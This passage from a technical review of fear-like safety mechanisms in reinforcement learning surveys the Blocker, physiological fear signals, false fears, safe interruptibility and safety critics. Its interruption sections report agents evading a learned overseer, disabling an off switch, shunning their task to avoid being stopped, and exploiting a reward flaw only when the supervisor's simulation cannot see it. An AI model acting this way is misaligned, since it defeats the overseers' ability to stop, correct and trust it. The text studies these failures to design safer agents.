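- In Space Invaders, where the agent was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers, there were also none.
- In Road Runner, where the agent had to finish the first level without dying, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. That is still about 100 deaths in a million frames.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. A separate Blocker can thus pass one person's knowledge of danger to many agents.

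In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second. The agent could therefore score more by finding deaths that the Blocker would miss. An early version of the Blocker failed after 16 million frames, when the agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. Few training images would have looked like that, so the Blocker probably did not detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

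The learned cues for danger are therefore weakest where the agent would gain most by evading them. A fear model used in the reward could have the same problem, because a policy that maximises reward will also favour dangerous states with mistakenly low fear scores.

#### How much human time it takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

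In Pong, the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples. One observation in 166 was catastrophic, and a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, which works out to about 4.4 hours of human time.

The middle term makes the overseer's job longer when the agent is more careful, because a careful agent produces few examples of the catastrophes the Blocker has to recognise. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If it had been that careful from the start, the overseer would have had to watch for 110 days without a break to collect the same 120 examples.

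Some dangers also appear only late in a task. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching all those frames would take at least a year. They suggest calling the overseer only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar place, a strategy that Plaut and colleagues later analysed mathematically. Another suggestion is to let an agent seek out catastrophes in a simulator, which would provide examples quickly and harmlessly.

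If the overseer never makes a mistake, the agent can learn to avoid disasters without first causing one. This is a major advantage over learning from crashes, but it takes the overseer's time and depends on them recognising the danger and reacting in time. The experiments included only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. Losing a point in Pong, by contrast, may follow from an error hundreds of frames earlier, which an overseer would need much more skill to identify.

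### Fear signals from human bodies

An overseer has to make a decision about every action, but the human body reacts to danger automatically, and a sensor can record that reaction without the person having to do anything. When someone is startled or anxious, blood vessels in the skin narrow, so each heartbeat sends less blood to the fingertips.

In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used drivers' pulse responses to train a simulated car. Four experienced drivers each steered through a virtual maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes while wearing a pulse sensor on one finger. A neural network then learned to predict the strength of the pulse from the view through the windscreen, on a scale from 0 to 1 where low values indicate stress. In one recording, the driver's pulse weakened before the car hit a wall.

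The network's typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19 on the last quarter of each recording, which it had not trained on. These frames came from the same drivers in the same maze, so the test gives little evidence of whether the network would recognise danger on an unfamiliar road.

The car, controlled by a DQN, then learned from a mixed reward:

total reward = w × task reward + (1 − w) × predicted pulse

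The car was rewarded for speed, distance or reaching a goal, depending on the experiment, and a collision gave a reward of −10 and ended the episode. With w at 1, the car was an ordinary reinforcement learner. With w at 0, it learned only from the predicted pulse and barely moved. A value of about 0.25 worked best, and the car learned faster than the ordinary learner in all three tasks.

#### Whether the pulse itself helped

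The predicted pulse is never negative, so the car earned a reward for every step it survived, whereas Sidewalk imposed a penalty for each step. When w is 0.25, the direct penalty for a crash shrinks to 2.5 points, but crashing also forfeits up to 0.75 points on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that loss could add up to 75 points. Some of the car's caution may therefore have come from a steady bonus for staying alive, which a designer could provide without measuring a pulse.

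McDuff and Kapoor partly tested this by replacing the predicted pulse with a simple function of the distance to the nearest wall:

1 − exp(−distance)

This reward is also positive at every step, yet the car with the pulse signal earned more and had longer episodes in the speed task, which is evidence that the pulse network helped. However, the distance formula reaches 0.95 at three units from a wall, so it gives hardly any warning farther away. A formula that rose more slowly might have done as well as the pulse signal.

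McDuff and Kapoor suggest that the network also learned the risk of turning too fast. If it processed one image at a time, as their description implies, it could not have measured speed directly. They used the network trained on data from the driver whose pulse was hardest to predict, and found similar results with networks from the other three drivers. A rough signal may therefore be good enough, although the similar results also make it less clear how much the details of the human response matter.

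The main measure of safety was episode length, since a collision ended the episode. This measure works poorly when cars drive at different speeds, because a faster car can travel farther before a crash and still have a shorter episode. Collisions per kilometre would have been a clearer measure.

In another test, the weight on the pulse started at 100% and fell to 10% by the tenth episode and 1% by the hundredth. Cars trained this way had longer episodes than cars trained with a constant weight of 75%. Fear learned from others may therefore be most useful early on, before the agent has learned from the task itself.

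In this experiment, the human drivers crashed in simulation, and so did the DQN afterwards. On real roads, researchers could collect training data without requiring anyone to crash, by recording drivers' pulses during ordinary trips and near misses. But a DQN that explores by trial and error would still not be safe on those roads.

#### Passengers as a warning system

McDuff and Kapoor's car no longer needs a person once the network has learned to predict the pulse, but a system from China reads passengers' reactions during the journey. The study, led by Xiaofei Zhang of Tsinghua University, used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp to track changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity (HealthDay, 2025). When the signals indicate that passengers sense more risk or stress, the car drives more cautiously.

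The system learned faster than conventional methods and scored better on safety and comfort. The test scenarios were relatively simple, and the participants were similar in age and background. Comparing the system with a car that switched to cautious driving at random moments, or that always drove cautiously, would help to show how much of the benefit came from the brain signals and how much from slower driving.

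The changes in blood oxygen also take several seconds to peak. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 70 metres in five seconds, so the signal would come too late to help the car avoid a pedestrian who steps out from behind a lorry. It might still help with dangers that build up gradually, such as following another car too closely.

The passenger has to notice the danger but, unlike the expert who takes over from SAGE, does not have to know what the car should do. A passenger who is asleep or reading gives no warning. Passengers would also be among the first people hurt if the warning failed.

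## False alarms, outdated fears and wrong labels

A nervous passenger may tense up at a harmless shadow, and a fear learned from a real accident may outlast the hazard that caused it. An agent that avoids something it wrongly fears collects no evidence that could correct the mistake. Labels can also be wrong. If the training data record every human interruption as a bad outcome, a robot may learn to avoid being interrupted.

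### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named this trap the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. They proposed that people and organisations may look risk-averse simply because they repeat whatever has gone well.

Suppose that an option pays +3 or −1 with equal chance, and the alternative is to do nothing, for 0. The option is worth +1 on average, so a learner should keep choosing it. But a learner that quits as soon as its average turns negative will quit after the first try half the time. It may also quit later, for instance after one gain and four losses. The probability q that it ever quits satisfies

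q = ½ + ½q⁴

The first term covers an immediate loss. After an initial gain, the learner's total must fall by four points before it quits, and each one-point fall has the same probability q. Solving for q shows that the learner abandons a good option about 54% of the time.

Learners correct the opposite mistake, which is to overrate an option. If the payoffs were −3 and +1, half of all learners would start with a gain and overrate the option, but they would keep choosing it until the losses made them stop. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell describes how learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell also extends the theory to learners that choose the option less often instead of quitting completely.

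If the learner has to try the first option ten times before it may quit, it wrongly abandons that option less often, only about 8% of the time. But when the possible loss is a crash, ten tries could cause several crashes.

### Danger examples that stay in the buffer

Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear model is prone to the same trap if its danger buffer keeps every example. Suppose that a robot slipped several times on an icy ramp, which now accounts for 10% of the danger buffer. The ice has melted, but the robot avoids the ramp, so the ramp makes up only 0.1% of the 100,000 states in the safe buffer. A perfectly trained fear model then returns

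F = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.001) ≈ 0.99

Lowering the score to 0.5 would take 11,000 harmless visits to the ramp, and with a fear factor of 40 the penalty would still be 20 points. The penalty also discourages the robot from making those visits.

Pavlovian avoidance learning would need far fewer harmless visits, but if the agent never goes back, its estimate of future pain doesn't change either.

### Ways to lose a false fear

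One remedy is to let fear fade as the agent's predictions improve, as Pavlovian avoidance learning does with its weight ω. This weight depends on recent surprises in any situation, so a week of routine work indoors would reduce the robot's fear of the ramp whether or not the ice had melted. Even with less fear, the robot may still avoid the ramp, because the Q-value of crossing it still reflects the old falls.

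Deliberate re-testing provides direct evidence, but one harmless visit is weak evidence if the danger is intermittent. Suppose a hazard, if it still exists, causes an accident on one visit in ten, and the agent initially gives it a 50% chance of existing. One harmless visit lowers that probability only to 47%, and it takes 28 harmless visits to lower it to 5%. If the hazard still exists, 28 visits have a 95% chance of causing at least one accident. Re-testing is therefore more suitable when an accident would scrape a bumper than when it would cause a fatal fall, unless the agent can test a weaker version of the danger, such as crossing the ramp at walking pace with a safety line.

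A designer could instead delete danger examples after a fixed time. This brings back the forgetting that intrinsic fear was meant to prevent, because an agent beside a permanent cliff might have to fall again each time the old examples expired. Making expiry depend on evidence is safer. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues' fear field works this way, but it can still trap an agent that stops collecting the data it needs.

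Outside reassurance can correct a fear without exposing the agent to the danger. A person could inspect the ramp, or a temperature reading could rule out ice. This seems the best option when an accident would be irreversible, but a mistaken all-clear removes the protection immediately. Anyone who can give the all-clear could also send the robot into danger by giving a false one.

### How animals override a fear

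In extinction, repeated harmless encounters with a feared cue mostly add a new inhibition and leave the old association intact, as in Morén's model. This is why an extinguished fear often returns after a delay or in a new place.

Animals can also learn to suppress an innate fear. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) studied how mice stop fleeing from a dark shape that expands overhead. Mice that could run to a shelter often kept fleeing for several sessions before they stopped. To speed up learning, the researchers blocked the way to the shelter and showed shapes of increasing contrast. When they removed the barrier, the mice rarely fled even from the darkest shape.

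Mice learned faster when a barrier blocked their way to shelter. This fits the hot stove effect, since a mouse that reaches shelter doesn't find out what would have happened in the open. But the blocked mice also saw fainter shapes first, so the barrier may not be the only reason they learned faster.

The researchers then silenced a group of higher visual areas in the cortex and, at different times, the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a small region beneath the cortex that inhibits other regions.

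| Region silenced | When | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Higher visual areas | Before learning | Mice flee as usual |
| Higher visual areas | During learning | Mice fail to learn and keep fleeing afterwards |
| Higher visual areas | After learning | Mice still hold back from fleeing |
| vLGN | After learning | Mice flee again until the silencing ends |

The cortex is therefore needed to learn the lesson but not to apply it. The change occurs in the vLGN, which can block escape by inhibiting the superior colliculus. During learning, the brain's own cannabis-like molecules weaken the inhibition of certain vLGN neurons, which then respond more strongly to the shape. When Mederos and colleagues blocked the production of these molecules in the vLGN, the mice did not learn. When they activated the same neurons, even untrained mice fled less often.

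A learned brake holds back the escape response, which stays intact throughout. Mederos and colleagues think extinction of learned fears probably uses different circuits, though it also involves actively learning to hold back a response. An engineer could copy the learned brake by keeping an escape reflex fixed and training a separate component to suppress it. Removing that component would restore the reflex, but if badly trained, it could suppress the reflex during a real emergency.

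### Chronic pain as missing information

Pain can persist after an injury has healed. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, uses a model to argue that avoiding movement may contribute, because moving is one way to discover that the injury is gone. *Homeostasis after injury* (Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour, 2026) presents the same model as a journal article.

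In the model, a person is either injured or healthy but can't observe which. The person's belief, b, is the probability of being injured, and the model treats it as the level of lasting pain. There are four possible actions:

| Action | Value if injured | Value if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Be active | −400 | +100 |
| Rest and recover | +100 | −100 |
| Test the injury, for example by bending | −4 | 0 |
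| Wait | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Activity and rest are final choices. Testing and waiting provide information first, but testing provides more. Someone who had to decide immediately should rest whenever b is above 2/7, or about 29%, because activity is so harmful if the injury is real.

Mahajan and colleagues then simulated people who had already healed but were unsure of it. With the values in the table, they tested the injury, became confident that they were healthy, and usually chose activity. When the penalty for testing a real injury was 16 points instead of 4, they preferred to wait. They learned little from waiting, so the false belief lasted longer and more of them chose rest.

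Testing does not damage a healthy body in this model. The simulated people avoided it because, at a belief of 50%, they expected to lose 8 points instead of 2. Each choice was the best available given what they believed, so a false fear can last without a faulty decision rule.

The fear-avoidance model, an older psychological account, holds that fear of movement leads to inactivity, weaker muscles and disability, and so to more pain. Missing information could also contribute. Mahajan suggests that pacing activity might help, as might clearer external signs of recovery. For example, sciatica patients who start with muscle weakness tend to have better outcomes, perhaps because returning strength is an unmistakable sign of healing.

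The model demonstrates what could happen. Its injuries never heal or worsen during an episode, and its authors chose the values by hand and have not yet fitted the model to patients' behaviour.

A false belief can also survive evidence against it. In *A Bayesian model for chronic pain*, a simulated patient that strongly expected pain hardly changed its conclusion after harmless sensations. If someone is 99% sure of being injured, and a harmless sensation is twice as likely in a healthy body as in an injured one, the sensation lowers that belief only to 98%. Encouraging such a person to move would help slowly at best.

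Mahajan's thesis classifies excessive avoidance more broadly. A person may start with a wrong belief about the danger, respond to a correct belief with too strong a reflex or habit, or carry expectations that suited a dangerous environment into a safe one. These cases need different treatment, because more information does little to help someone who already knows that the danger has passed.

### When an interruption counts as harm

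Penalizing an agent for blocked moves, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong, gives it a reason to avoid those moves, but also a reason to stop the overseer from blocking them.

An agent that can't resist interruptions can still avoid them by not doing its job. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents that receive −1 when a supervisor presses an emergency stop and 0 otherwise. In one simulation, the supervisor stopped a spacecraft that was descending too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground. If even a careful landing has a 5% chance of being stopped, it scores −0.05 on average, while hovering scores 0.

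The outcome depends on how much information the interruptions provide. When the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids interruption, but many useless policies also avoid it when the supervisor stops only one kind of mistake. Pronovost and colleagues therefore also penalise the agent for departing from an earlier policy that encodes some knowledge of the task, and with this penalty their agent landed successfully. They prove that the ideal solution to this combined objective is never interrupted more than the earlier policy, but the method still needs a useful earlier policy.

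### Which learners ignore interruptions

An interruption can discourage an agent without an explicit penalty by making it miss a reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to about 0.5, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors, even though its owner considers carrying more important.

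Whether the robot learns this depends on its update rule. Q-learning updates each value as if the best-rated action will follow. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the next action that the robot actually takes, a′, so it moves each value towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Suppose that once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and a supervisor replaces carrying with stopping half the time. Q-learning uses the higher value, so it rates going outside at 0.9, above the 0.6 for sorting indoors. Sarsa averages over the actions taken, including the supervisor's, so it rates going outside at 0.45 and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by making Sarsa draw the next action, a′, from its own policy even when the supervisor has chosen a different one.

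The result holds only if the interruption replaces the robot's action and the robot records the replacement. If it logs "carry box" while a person picks the robot up and switches it off, the shutdown looks like a consequence of carrying, and Q-learning, too, will learn to avoid the shutdown. Deleting the interrupted episodes can introduce a different bias. For example, if a supervisor steps in before most crashes, the remaining records make speeding look safe.

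The proof also has a cost that matters for safety. To keep exploring, the agent must sometimes ignore the stop command while it learns. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the probability of obeying is 1 − 1/log(t) at step t, so after a million steps the agent still ignores about 7% of commands. The proof for Q-learning further assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible accidents. (They prove a weaker result without this assumption for an idealised agent that no computer could run.)

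*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together, provided each can observe what all the others do.

### Ignoring the off switch and ignoring damage

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, attributed the difference between the algorithms to whether they learn on-policy, meaning that they evaluate the policy they are following. Q-learning is off-policy and ignores interruptions, while Sarsa is on-policy and doesn't. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the difference instead depends on whether the learner's objective takes account of the changes that others make to its actions. The corrected form of Sarsa ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does, even though it is still on-policy.

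The researchers trained four algorithms in two of these environments. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random. Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary algorithm disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

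The whisky stands for any damage that makes an agent lose control of its own actions. An agent that ignores changes to its actions can't tell a supervisor's override from a failing motor, so ignoring them makes it easy to interrupt but also stops it from learning to protect itself. A designer can make an agent that accepts interruption and still learns to protect itself by recording overrides as changes to the action and damage as a change in the world, but the designer must know in advance which is which.

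A third experiment suggests why indifference may still be worth having. The agent could exploit a flaw in its reward, but a supervisor first simulated its policy and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw in the simulation. In all 100 runs, the evolutionary algorithm found a policy that exploited the flaw only in the real task. Q-learning's policy exploited it in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's behaviour is preferable, although it earns less reward, because it reveals the flaw.

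### Handing control back

The ability to stop an agent remains a standard safety requirement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends override mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. But even an agent with no incentive to resist an override may behave badly once it regains control.

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated drone that flies to a destination through other air traffic. Its sensors give incomplete information, so its policy keeps a running memory of what it has observed. During an override, someone else flies the drone, and the memory keeps updating with observations that result from their manoeuvres, which makes it less informative about the traffic and the route.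 After the policy regains control, its altered actions put the drone on a different path, which can disturb the memory further and raise the risk of a collision.

To fix this, Conrad and colleagues tested three designs that signalled to the policy when an interruption was happening and changed how its memory processed that period. The best one reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% and interruption-caused mission failures by 69%, with no loss of performance in uninterrupted flights. The simulated drone flew at a constant speed and could only steer left or right, so a real aircraft might benefit less.

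## Do fear modules differ from penalties and constraints?

In their equations, most fear modules are penalties. Intrinsic fear subtracts λF(s′) from the Q-learning target, which has the same effect as subtracting it from the reward. SAGE trains its Q-networks towards almost the same target:

y = r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − λF′]

Here F′ is the fear score at the next step. Apart from how each system picks the next action a′, the only difference is that SAGE discounts the penalty by one step. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* calls SAGE's fear term a "bounded additive correction to the return", which would describe any ordinary penalty equally well.

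The driving systems also state their goals as constraints. SAGE and FNI-RL both maximise reward under a limit on fear, and the ordinary policy in Rong and colleagues' Brain-SAD solves

maximise E[Q] subject to E[Ψ] ≤ ε_F and KL(new policy ‖ old policy) ≤ ε_KL

Ψ is the fear cost and ε_F is its limit. The KL divergence measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones. An engineer could replace Ψ with a plain collision cost and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

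On this evidence, "fear" could be just another name for a cost. A fear module can still differ from a penalty or constraint in where it gets its information, how it stores that information and how it affects the agent's choices. Penalties and constraints also differ from each other, even when they use the same cost.

### Two routes and a crash budget

Suppose an agent makes many trips and can choose between two routes. The safe route earns 5 points and never ends in a crash. The risky route earns 10 points, but 10% of trips on it end in a crash, and the reward does not account for the damage. The designer accepts a crash on at most 5% of all trips.

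If the agent takes the risky route with probability q, it earns 5 + 5q on average and crashes with probability 0.1q. The budget limits q to at most 0.5, so the best policy takes each route half the time and earns 7.5 on average.

A fixed penalty c per crash makes the risky route worth 10 − 0.1c, so the agent's choice depends on whether c is above or below 50:

| Objective | Trips on the risky route | Average payment | Crash rate |
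|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 40 | 100% | 10 | 10% |
| Penalty of exactly 50 | Any share | 5 to 10 | 0 to 10% |
| Penalty of 60 | None | 5 | 0 |
| Crash budget of 5% | 50% | 7.5 | 5% |

With a penalty of 50, both routes are worth 5, so every mixture of them scores the same. No fixed penalty makes the half-and-half policy better than every other policy.

The Lagrangian method searches for the price of 50 automatically. Suppose that after each round it changes the multiplier by 100 times the gap between the crash rate and the budget. Starting from 42, the multiplier rises to 47 and then 52, at which point the agent switches to the safe route. The multiplier then falls back to 47, the agent returns to the risky route, and the cycle repeats. Over many rounds, the agent earns about 7.5 and crashes on about 5% of trips, but each individual policy crashes on either 10% of trips or none. (A softmax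 policy can settle on an even mixture, because it chooses equally often between routes with equal scores.)

Intrinsic fear behaves like the fixed penalty but on a different scale. In the earlier example of inflated fear scores, a state with a 10% risk got a score of 0.92. If the risky route passes through one such state and the safe route has a score of zero, the agent switches to the safe route once λ exceeds about 5.5.

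The budget has an advantage when rewards are large. If the risky route earned 1,000 points, an agent with a penalty of 60 would take it every time, while the constrained agent would take it on only half of its trips. A budget therefore suits a designer who knows how many accidents are tolerable but not how many points to deduct for each one. If the designer does know the right deduction, a penalty is better. For example, if a crash does 80 points of damage, the risky route is worth only 2 points, yet the constrained agent still takes it half the time.

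### How large a crash penalty has to be

SAGE charges a one-off penalty for an actual violation, in addition to the fear term. Its developers assume that once the agent is on an unsafe path, a violation follows within H steps. They then choose a penalty large enough to make the best unsafe path worth less than the worst safe one:

c* = (r_max − r_min) / (γᴴ(1 − γ)) + λ/γᴴ − r_max/(1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, a horizon of 10 steps and λ = 1, this gives 110.57 + 1.11 − 100, or about 11.7.

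The best unsafe path earns 1 point on each of ten steps, worth a total of 9.56 after discounting, and then loses 0.904 times the penalty. The worst safe path earns nothing and loses 1 point to fear. The two paths have equal returns when the penalty is 11.7.

The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If a violation could take 100 steps to occur, the sufficient penalty would be about 176. The derivation also subtracts the fear term only once per path, whereas SAGE's learning target subtracts it at every step. If a safe path earns nothing and has an average fear score of 0.2, the fear penalties add up to about 20 points, and the penalty for a violation would have to be about 32 to keep that path ahead of the best unsafe one. With a smaller penalty, the agent could lose fewer points by crashing, which ends the fear penalties, than by staying on the safe path, as in Sanchez and colleagues'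 street experiment.

Even a sufficient penalty doesn't limit the probability of a crash, because the derivation compares a path that certainly ends in a violation with one that certainly doesn't. Consider an agent that expects to earn 1 point per step forever, which is worth 100 after discounting. Leaving the fear term aside, it would still accept a crash risk of almost 0.9% for one extra point.

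### When shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Some kinds of reward shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for a signal of the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any fixed score for states, called a potential. Over a whole path, each state's score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After discounting, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), the starting state's contribution, which is the same for every policy.

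A designer could turn fear into such a signal by setting Φ(s) = −λF(s). Suppose λ is 10 and the fear score is 1 in a danger state and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.99, entering the danger state subtracts 9.9 points. Leaving it on the next step adds 10 points, or 9.9 when discounted to the time of entry, so the visit carries no net penalty.

The potential has to be zero when an episode ends, so a crash must also cancel the penalty the agent received for approaching it. The agent therefore gets an early warning, but its total penalty for crashing is no larger than under the original reward. This kind of fear could help an agent learn sooner that a crash is bad, but it could not make up for a reward function that penalizes crashes too little.

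Intrinsic fear adds no later bonus to cancel its penalty, so a path with five steps in a danger zone can lose up to 5λ compared with one that avoids the zone. The penalty can therefore change which policy is best, which is why Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the lost reward rather than proving that no reward is lost.

"Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear" criticises other safety methods for changing the objective everywhere, whereas intrinsic fear is supposed to change it only near known catastrophes. This is an advantage over methods such as penalising all variation in reward. But it depends on fear scores staying close to zero in safe states, and training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples makes that less likely.

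### Constrained learners

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits each update so that the algorithm can predict its effect on cost. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that satisfies two conditions:

C(old policy) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

KL(old policy ‖ new policy) ≤ δ

C is the expected cost, d is the budget, and δ is the largest permitted change in the policy. The cost advantage, A_C, is how much more an action adds to the cost than the old policy does on average in the same state. For example, if the current cost is 0.04, the budget is 0.05 and γ is 0.99, the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions can be at most 0.0001. The prediction is reliable only if the new policy visits roughly the same states as the old one, so the algorithm also limits how far the policy can change.

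The basic Lagrangian method makes no such prediction, but it works surprisingly well. Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested it on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks they introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms kept to the cost limit more reliably than CPO.

Both approaches were still in use in 2026. Coursey and colleagues built on CPO in their household-robot experiments, while SAGE and Brain-SAD use Lagrangian updates. But the SAGE and Brain-SAD teams tested their systems on driving and navigation tasks they chose themselves, so their results can't be compared directly with those of constrained learners on Safety Gym.

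### Safety critics

A safety critic is the closest engineering counterpart to a fear model. It is a network that estimates the probability of a future failure, much as a Q-network estimates future reward. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define it as

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

I(s) is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ_safe gives less weight to failures further in the future, so it serves the same purpose as the fear radius but without a sharp cut-off. Unlike Lipton and colleagues' fear model, the critic has the action as an input as well as the state.

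Their method, SQRL, has two phases. The agent first practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. It then learns the real task with the critic in place. At each step it samples several actions from its policy and discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε. If none remain, it takes the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk. A Lagrangian penalty also trains the policy to propose safer actions.

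Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on the behaviour of the filtered policy. If it were trained on all the agent's past behaviour, it could rate a safe action as dangerous only because an early, poor policy crashed soon afterwards. Intrinsic fear has this problem because its danger buffer keeps labels from old policies.

They tested SQRL on three simulated tasks:

- An agent had to reach a goal either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer detour. It fell in only 1% of the time while learning. With a threshold of 5% it took the detour, and with 20% it crossed the bridge.
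- A four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second had to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while an unconstrained learner fell about three times as often.
- A robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but an unconstrained learner performed the task better.

The theoretical guarantee is less reassuring than these results. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below ε, assuming among other things that the critic is accurate and has been trained on all the relevant situations. But discounting understates risks that build up slowly. If γ_safe were 0.7 and every step carried a 1% chance of failure, the critic would return only 2.3%. A threshold of 5% would allow this indefinitely, although the agent would have a 63% chance of failing within 100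 steps.

#### A critic that overestimates danger

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, do without a separate practice task. Their critic learns during the main task but deliberately overestimates danger. They add this term to its training loss:

α (E[Q_C for recorded actions] − E[Q_C for actions the current policy would choose])

Minimising this term lowers the risk estimate for actions in the data and raises it for actions the current policy is likely to choose. If the policy has rarely tried one of these likely actions, the action's risk estimate is therefore higher than the data alone would justify.

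The agent then samples up to 100 actions and looks for one whose estimated risk is below a threshold:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

χ is the permitted failure rate. If χ is 3%, the recent rate is 1% and γ is 0.99, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate is above 3%, the threshold becomes negative and no action can pass, so the agent takes the safest one it has sampled. The agent becomes more cautious after accidents, without any model of fear.

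Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared this method with an unconstrained learner, the same learner with a fixed penalty of 10 per failure, CPO, and a safety critic that used an ensemble to estimate uncertainty. The five simulated tasks included steering around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. The conservative critic reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar or better rewards. CPO and the ensemble critic also reached a failure rate near zero, but later in training.

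The penalised learner is a weak baseline, because a penalty of 10 may be far too small for the rewards in some of the tasks. The results are also somewhat uncertain because each method was run four times. The agent failed many times even when χ was zero, mainly because an untrained critic can't recognise danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent with no other information must fail at least a few times.

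Their theorem limits the failure rate after each update, but the limit can be very loose. One of its terms is

√(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ and ε_C both at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, this term is about 14, which is meaningless as a limit on a probability. The critic's deliberate overestimate lowers the bound, but in this case it would have to be about 0.14, or 14 times the largest real advantage.

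#### A separate policy for recovery

*Recovery RL*, by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, uses a safety critic to switch between two policies, much as Brain-SAD does with its fear signal. The critic first learns from recorded failures. The task policy acts when its proposed action has a low estimated risk. Otherwise, a recovery policy trained only to reduce risk takes over.

Several of the rival methods used the same safety critic in a penalty or constraint on a single policy. The comparison therefore tested how best to use the critic's output, and separate policies for the task and for safety balanced successes and violations better. This supports separating the two, but the safety policy need not resemble fear.

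### What a fear module might add

Arguments that fear is more than a penalty are based on memory, the choice of actions, uncertainty and outside knowledge, but ordinary constrained methods have a version of each.

#### Memory that rewards cannot overwrite

Later rewards cannot erase the Pavlovian system's record of pain. They can't erase a safety critic's estimates either, because the critic learns only from failures.

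Separate storage doesn't by itself change what an agent should do. For any fixed policy π with perfectly learned values and a single discount factor,

Qπ for the reward r − λc = Qπ for r − λ · (Qπ for c)

Here c is the cost. A single network trained on the combined reward therefore gives each action the same score as two separate networks would. Separate networks are useful because real networks are imperfect. A designer can protect the danger network from forgetting, or change λ without retraining both networks from scratch. Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer offers the same protection, and an engineer could also give such a buffer to a safety critic.

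A lasting memory also doesn't guarantee lasting avoidance. In Pavlovian avoidance learning, suppose ω is 0.5 and the agent expects 0.5 points of pain. It will go forward if that action's Q-value is more than 0.5 higher than the Q-value for withdrawing. The agent still remembers the pain, but the expected reward outweighs it. Under a strict budget, a higher reward could not justify exceeding the limit.

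#### A bias on actions

Pavlovian avoidance learning and SQRL's filter both act directly on the agent's choice, so they work as soon as the danger signal is available, without waiting for a penalty to change the Q-values. They also affect only the current decision, whereas a penalty in the Q-values spreads back to earlier states and can make the agent avoid the whole approach to a danger.

SQRL provides some of the best evidence that direct control helps. Srinivasan and colleagues gave all the comparison methods, including CPO, the same practice phase. One of them started from SQRL's own practised policy and used the same critic's risk estimate as a penalty, but had no filter. SQRL had fewer failures during learning than this method. The filter is the most likely reason, although SQRL also applied its penalty in a different part of training.

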